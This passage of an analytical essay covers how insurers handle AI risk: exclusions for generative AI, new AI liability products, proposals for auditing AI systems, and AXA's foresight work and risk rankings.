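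W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Berkley's especially broad wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an injured person who mentions AI in a lawsuit could remove the insurance that would have paid them.

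Insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody will know how far the exclusions have spread until policies come up for renewal. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records already in force by mid-2026, with no replacement cover from insurers licensed in the states concerned.

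Exclusions are a crude way to make companies careful, because a firm that checks everything its AI produces loses the same cover as a firm that checks nothing. Kenneally told Hinton that many companies have lost cover without knowing it, and those companies have no reason to change anything.

CSIS overstates insurers' power, at least over the companies that build the most capable models, when it argues that many businesses, perhaps most, are effectively prohibited from activities they can't insure. OpenAI has kept selling AI although it reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks and faces claims for billions. Anthropic also kept selling AI after agreeing to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers have more power over a small supplier whose customers won't sign a contract without proof of insurance.

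### Policies written for AI

While general policies are losing AI cover, specialised ones are appearing. PYMNTS puts their limits at $2 million to $50 million and their premiums at anything from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. CSIS describes these examples:

| Insurer | What it covers | Conditions or limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than agreed | Customer and insurer set an accuracy or error target in advance |
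| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf | Up to $50 million; certification and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

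Nothing links Wendling to the October 2024 policy from AXA XL, which belongs to her former employer. The policy doesn't help a company that only uses a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can question a customer about a model the customer controls, but a customer who uses someone else's model may know little more about it than the insurer does.

Other insurers have added AI to existing policies. Beazley clarified how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). Its underwriters also ask how a customer manages AI as a condition of cover. CFC now explicitly covers AI in its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

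In November 2026 Cowbell began offering a policy to small and medium-sized American firms that use AI agents. It covers their own losses and other people's claims when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, according to Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026). To show that an agent exceeded its authority, a firm presumably has to have defined that authority first, so the policy may encourage clearer limits. The start-up Harbor plans to go further, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It would monitor all of a client's agents, much as AXA Drive monitors driving, but would also block bad actions. It would then insure the remaining risk.

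AIUC sets the most demanding conditions in the table, because its customers must pass repeated tests by outsiders. To justify these conditions, AIUC will have to show that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than uncertified ones. Otherwise a rival can skip the tests, charge less and win AIUC's customers, as in the invoice example.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and predicted that a separate market would develop, as one had for cyber risks. The new policies support their prediction that insurers would offer cover. But if Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the cyber market grew large without insurers doing much to discipline their customers.

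As a remedy, CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper. A Connecticut law sets up a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, starting in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and verification will count as evidence in their favour in civil lawsuits. The scheme provides the external audits that Wendling probably favoured, but not the binding standards she wanted, because a careless company can stay out. Illinois and New York require audits of developers of the most advanced models, but neither state licenses the auditors. Developers can therefore choose a lenient auditor, which gives auditors competing for their business a reason to be lenient.

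## How an insurer's foresight team can warn of new risks

An insurer has to notice a risk before it can price it, attach conditions to it or exclude it. Noticing new risks was part of Wendling's job at AXA. In her May 2017 talk in Paris, she described how she did this and how unwelcome it was to some of her colleagues.

### The Foresight Squad

When Wendling arrived at AXA and began working on driverless cars, many colleagues thought the subject was science fiction and expected nothing significant for about twenty years. She teamed up with four other people, some of them from the company's research fund and its emerging-risks department. They called themselves the Foresight Squad, after the special forces that go first into difficult terrain. The squad belonged to no department and chose its own subjects.

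The squad began with about a hundred interviews on how to insure driverless cars. Some time after it delivered its report, AXA's motor insurance team asked for help setting up a partnership with a large carmaker that had approached the team about insuring such cars.

This is the only study whose outcome she described. It is weaker evidence for foresight than it looks, because the carmaker contacted the motor team itself and AXA would have heard of the opportunity without the squad. The study probably gave AXA a few people who had already thought about the problem and could help at once. That has some value, since a carmaker that gets no useful answer can go to another insurer.

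Her colleagues' forecast of a twenty-year wait for driverless cars was wrong. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix about six years later, in 2020. The forecast was less wrong for France, AXA's home market, because Waymo has done almost all its driving in American cities.

By 2017 the squad was spending four to nine months on each subject and finishing with a workshop, where participants picked three concepts to explore. Wendling admitted that participants were generally not very happy to be there. The squad then launched pilots to test the concepts. It had just completed a report on smart cities, with pilots planned for Britain, Mexico City and Singapore, and was about to start on the future of work.

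Wendling put this resistance down to the nature of the work. Foresight deals with subjects that frighten people and aren't yet current, and its practitioners have no figures on future profits to show. She called foresight a combat sport, borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. She had expected the carmaker's partnership to make later studies easier, but each new subject involved different people with other priorities, so she had to fight resistance again each time.

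The lack of figures is probably the most serious obstacle. A manager with targets for this year can compare two discounts for existing customers, but can't compare either with a report on cars that nobody sells yet. Pilots help because they produce the first figures, and Wendling called experimentation the best ally of foresight. She complained that once a pilot had made a subject credible, a dedicated team took it over, though this was surely what AXA wanted.

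No department head could stop the squad from studying an unwelcome subject, but the drawback of this independence was that the squad couldn't make any department act on what it found. Managers' resistance to a warning doesn't show that the warning is right, since they also resist bad ideas. Wendling named only two finished studies, which is too few to judge how often the squad chose its subjects well.

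### Prediction and fiction

At the September 2017 panel on whether AI would replace company directors, Wendling said technological change was easier to predict than its social, political and business effects, according to SCOR. SCOR's summary recommends fiction and "critical design" (designing imaginary products to make people question them) for such subjects, because these methods give an overall view of how deep a disruption might go. The recommendation is almost certainly hers, since it appears between two remarks attributed to her.

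Her story of the building worker with robotic arms is a short fiction of this kind. It shows a gap in insurance cover that would exist whenever such arms went on sale, so it can be useful without accurately forecasting when that will happen.

Fiction is much less useful for judging how likely an event is, because vivid detail makes the event seem more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. An insurer that uses stories to plan therefore needs to estimate the probabilities separately.

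Generative AI also fits poorly with Wendling's view that technology is the easier part to predict, because here the technology was the bigger surprise. In 2017 she described chatbots that answered customers' questions about their policies, but there is no record of her expecting software that could write essays and computer code within a few years. Her concerns about liability, discrimination and unexplained decisions have held up better.

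AXA still uses fiction and now publishes it. Its *Foresight* page lists *Progress Land* (2022), a journey through an imaginary territory, and the 2025 report, which has ten "what if" scenarios set between 2035 and 2065. There is no evidence that Wendling influenced either, though both fit the approach she recommended.

### What insurers notice and what they miss

An insurer's main advantage in spotting new dangers is the number of claims it receives. If a faulty phone charger burns down one home in 20,000 each year, a local electrician will probably never see a case, but an insurer that covers a million homes will get about 50 claims a year. Wendling said that AXA, for example, could easily identify the most dangerous roads in a French *département*, and she thought local politicians might want the information when deciding where to invest.

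However, claims handlers have to record the specific cause. If they file all 50 fires under "electrical fault", the insurer won't see that the charger caused them. Similarly, an insurer that records an AI system's mistaken payment as an employee's error won't see that the AI caused it.

Customers' questions and requests can arrive before any loss has happened, as the carmaker's did. Wendling also described patients and dog owners who organised in their thousands and asked AXA what it could offer them. But customers ask about dangers they have already heard of, so their questions can also come late. In October 2026, the broker WTW said clients were questioning whether their policies cover losses from generative AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*. Standard exclusions for generative AI had become available to American insurers nine months earlier.

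Some harms never produce a claim. A driver who pays €16 a year too much because of his car's colour doesn't know it. The man in Wendling's talk whose phone won't let him go home has no bill to send to an insurer. Exclusions hide more harms from insurers, because a company whose policy excludes AI has little reason to report an AI failure. The more insurers exclude AI, the less they will learn about it from claims.

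Claims also come too late when a harm takes decades to appear. Asbestos is the worst case, although some insurers noticed the danger early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the American insurer Prudential, wrote in a report published by the US government that life insurers in the United States and Canada generally turned asbestos workers away because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Industry went on using asbestos for more than half a century, and the resulting claims helped bring Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, close to collapse in the early 1990s. The life insurers had protected themselves by refusing customers, but this didn't help the workers and evidently did little to help the insurers who covered their employers.

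### Did the squad's warnings leave AXA?

The squad's purpose was partly commercial. Wendling wanted AXA to anticipate upheavals and always be first in fields that the law had not yet settled. She said that because the company had taken an early interest in casual work, it was ready when start-ups such as Deliveroo, whose bicycle couriers lacked the usual protections, needed insurance to launch. Wanting to be first also gave AXA a reason not to share the squad's findings.

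There is no known public version of the driverless-car report, and the minutes don't mention any outside readers. Wendling did take other work to regulators. She arranged for officials from the ACPR, the French insurance supervisor, to meet the head of AXA's Shanghai lab, who told them how large China's insurance start-ups had become. She called the discussion decisive in starting experiments in France, which included regular meetings to decide whether a new product protected customers well enough and whether it might make the insurer unstable.

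Some of what AXA learned reached the authorities, but it was a warning about competitors. Wendling had told the seminar that lighter rules had let Chinese insurers experiment for years and that they would eventually expand into Europe. AXA had an interest in persuading its supervisor to allow experiments at home. She also spoke about liability and discrimination at public events, but there is no record of whether any regulator acted on those remarks.

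Other insurers were publishing warnings at the time. In its *Emerging Risks Report* (2017) for the quarter in which Wendling spoke, XL Catlin told underwriters and clients that AI might bring operational, regulatory and legal uncertainties. That November, the CRO Forum, a group of chief risk officers from large insurers and reinsurers, predicted in *Autonomous Machines* (2017) that such machines would affect almost every economic sector. The paper was public, but its prediction was too broad to give readers outside the industry much to act on.

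### AI in the industry's risk rankings

The CRO Forum has updated a "risk radar" every year since 2005. It sorts risks by their expected impact and by when insurers will first feel it, according to SCOR's *2016 Risk Radar, a CRO Forum publication* (2016). The 2016 edition rated AI a medium risk that might have significant effects within one to five years, according to an article by Jennifer Coleman, a risk manager at SCOR. As a general warning, the rating was reasonable and if anything slightly early, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a year after that period ended.

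The CRO Forum's description of AI risk became little more precise between 2019 and 2022. CRO Forum's *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2019) lists AI because machines might begin to decide on people's behalf, with unforeseen risks and "complex liability issues". CRO Forum's *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2022) uses nearly identical wording but adds some sentences on regulation and on proposals for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Almost any later AI accident would fit this description. A separate 2022 entry on digital misinformation is more useful because it warns of faked photos, videos and text and notes that they could affect claims handling, which at least gives an insurer a place to start checking.

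AXA's own survey, the Future Risks Report, offers a clearer test because it ranks risks by number. Nothing links Wendling to it beyond the fact that her squad included people from the emerging-risks department. The 2017 edition was the work of the Emerging Risks Team in Group Risk Management. AXA (2023) traces the survey to 2014, when it was an internal exercise with 156 respondents, and the company first published it in 2018. The recent rankings for "AI and big data" are:

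| Edition | Rank among experts | Rank among the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 14th | 19th |
| 2023 | 4th | 11th |
| 2024 | 4th | 10th |
| 2025 | 4th | 7th |
| 2026 | 1st | 2nd |

AXA's expert ranking gave no early warning of generative AI. AXA (2022) released that year's edition on 24 October, five weeks before ChatGPT appeared. According to the historical chart in AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), AI had made the experts' top ten once in the previous two years, so it had fallen in the ranking shortly before ChatGPT's release. The big rise came afterwards, and AXA linked it to the attention ChatGPT was getting.

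AXA says its experts have been ahead of events on other risks. The best example is pandemics, which entered the experts' top ten risks in 2016, returned in 2018 and rose again in 2019, before Covid-19. Even so, AXA spent much of 2020 in dispute with French restaurant owners over whether their policies covered closures, and in 2021 it offered them €300 million to settle. Climate change is a weaker example. Its rise from outside the top ten in 2014 to first place in 2015, just before the Paris climate conference, looks more like a response to the news.

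American risk managers seem to react similarly. In the Society of Actuaries' *Emerging Risk Survey Reveals Risk Managers' Top Concerns*, climate change fell from first to fourth between November 2023 and May 2024, while disruptive technology took first place. The society suspects recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events.

In 2025, 82% of AXA's "experts" worked at AXA, and the survey included all staff, not only specialists. They chose five risks from a list of 25 by their possible impact on society over the next five to ten years, not by what insurers will have to pay for. Those who chose AI most often cited a threat to humanity's existence in 2023, but their main concern in 2025 was human rights. They can't have learned either from AXA's claims files, so the ranking is better evidence of what worries people in insurance than of what insurers' own data show.

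The newest edition, from October 2026, is the first in which experts rank AI above climate change. Of those who put AI among their top risks, only 9% think public authorities are well prepared for it, and 3% in Europe, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). Part of AI's rise from fourth place could come from a change in the survey. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) offered respondents 20 risks, five fewer than the year before. The 2025 list had separate entries for disruptive technologies, the ethics of technology, and smart and autonomous systems. If AXA merged or dropped any of these, some respondents may have chosen AI instead without being more worried about it than before.
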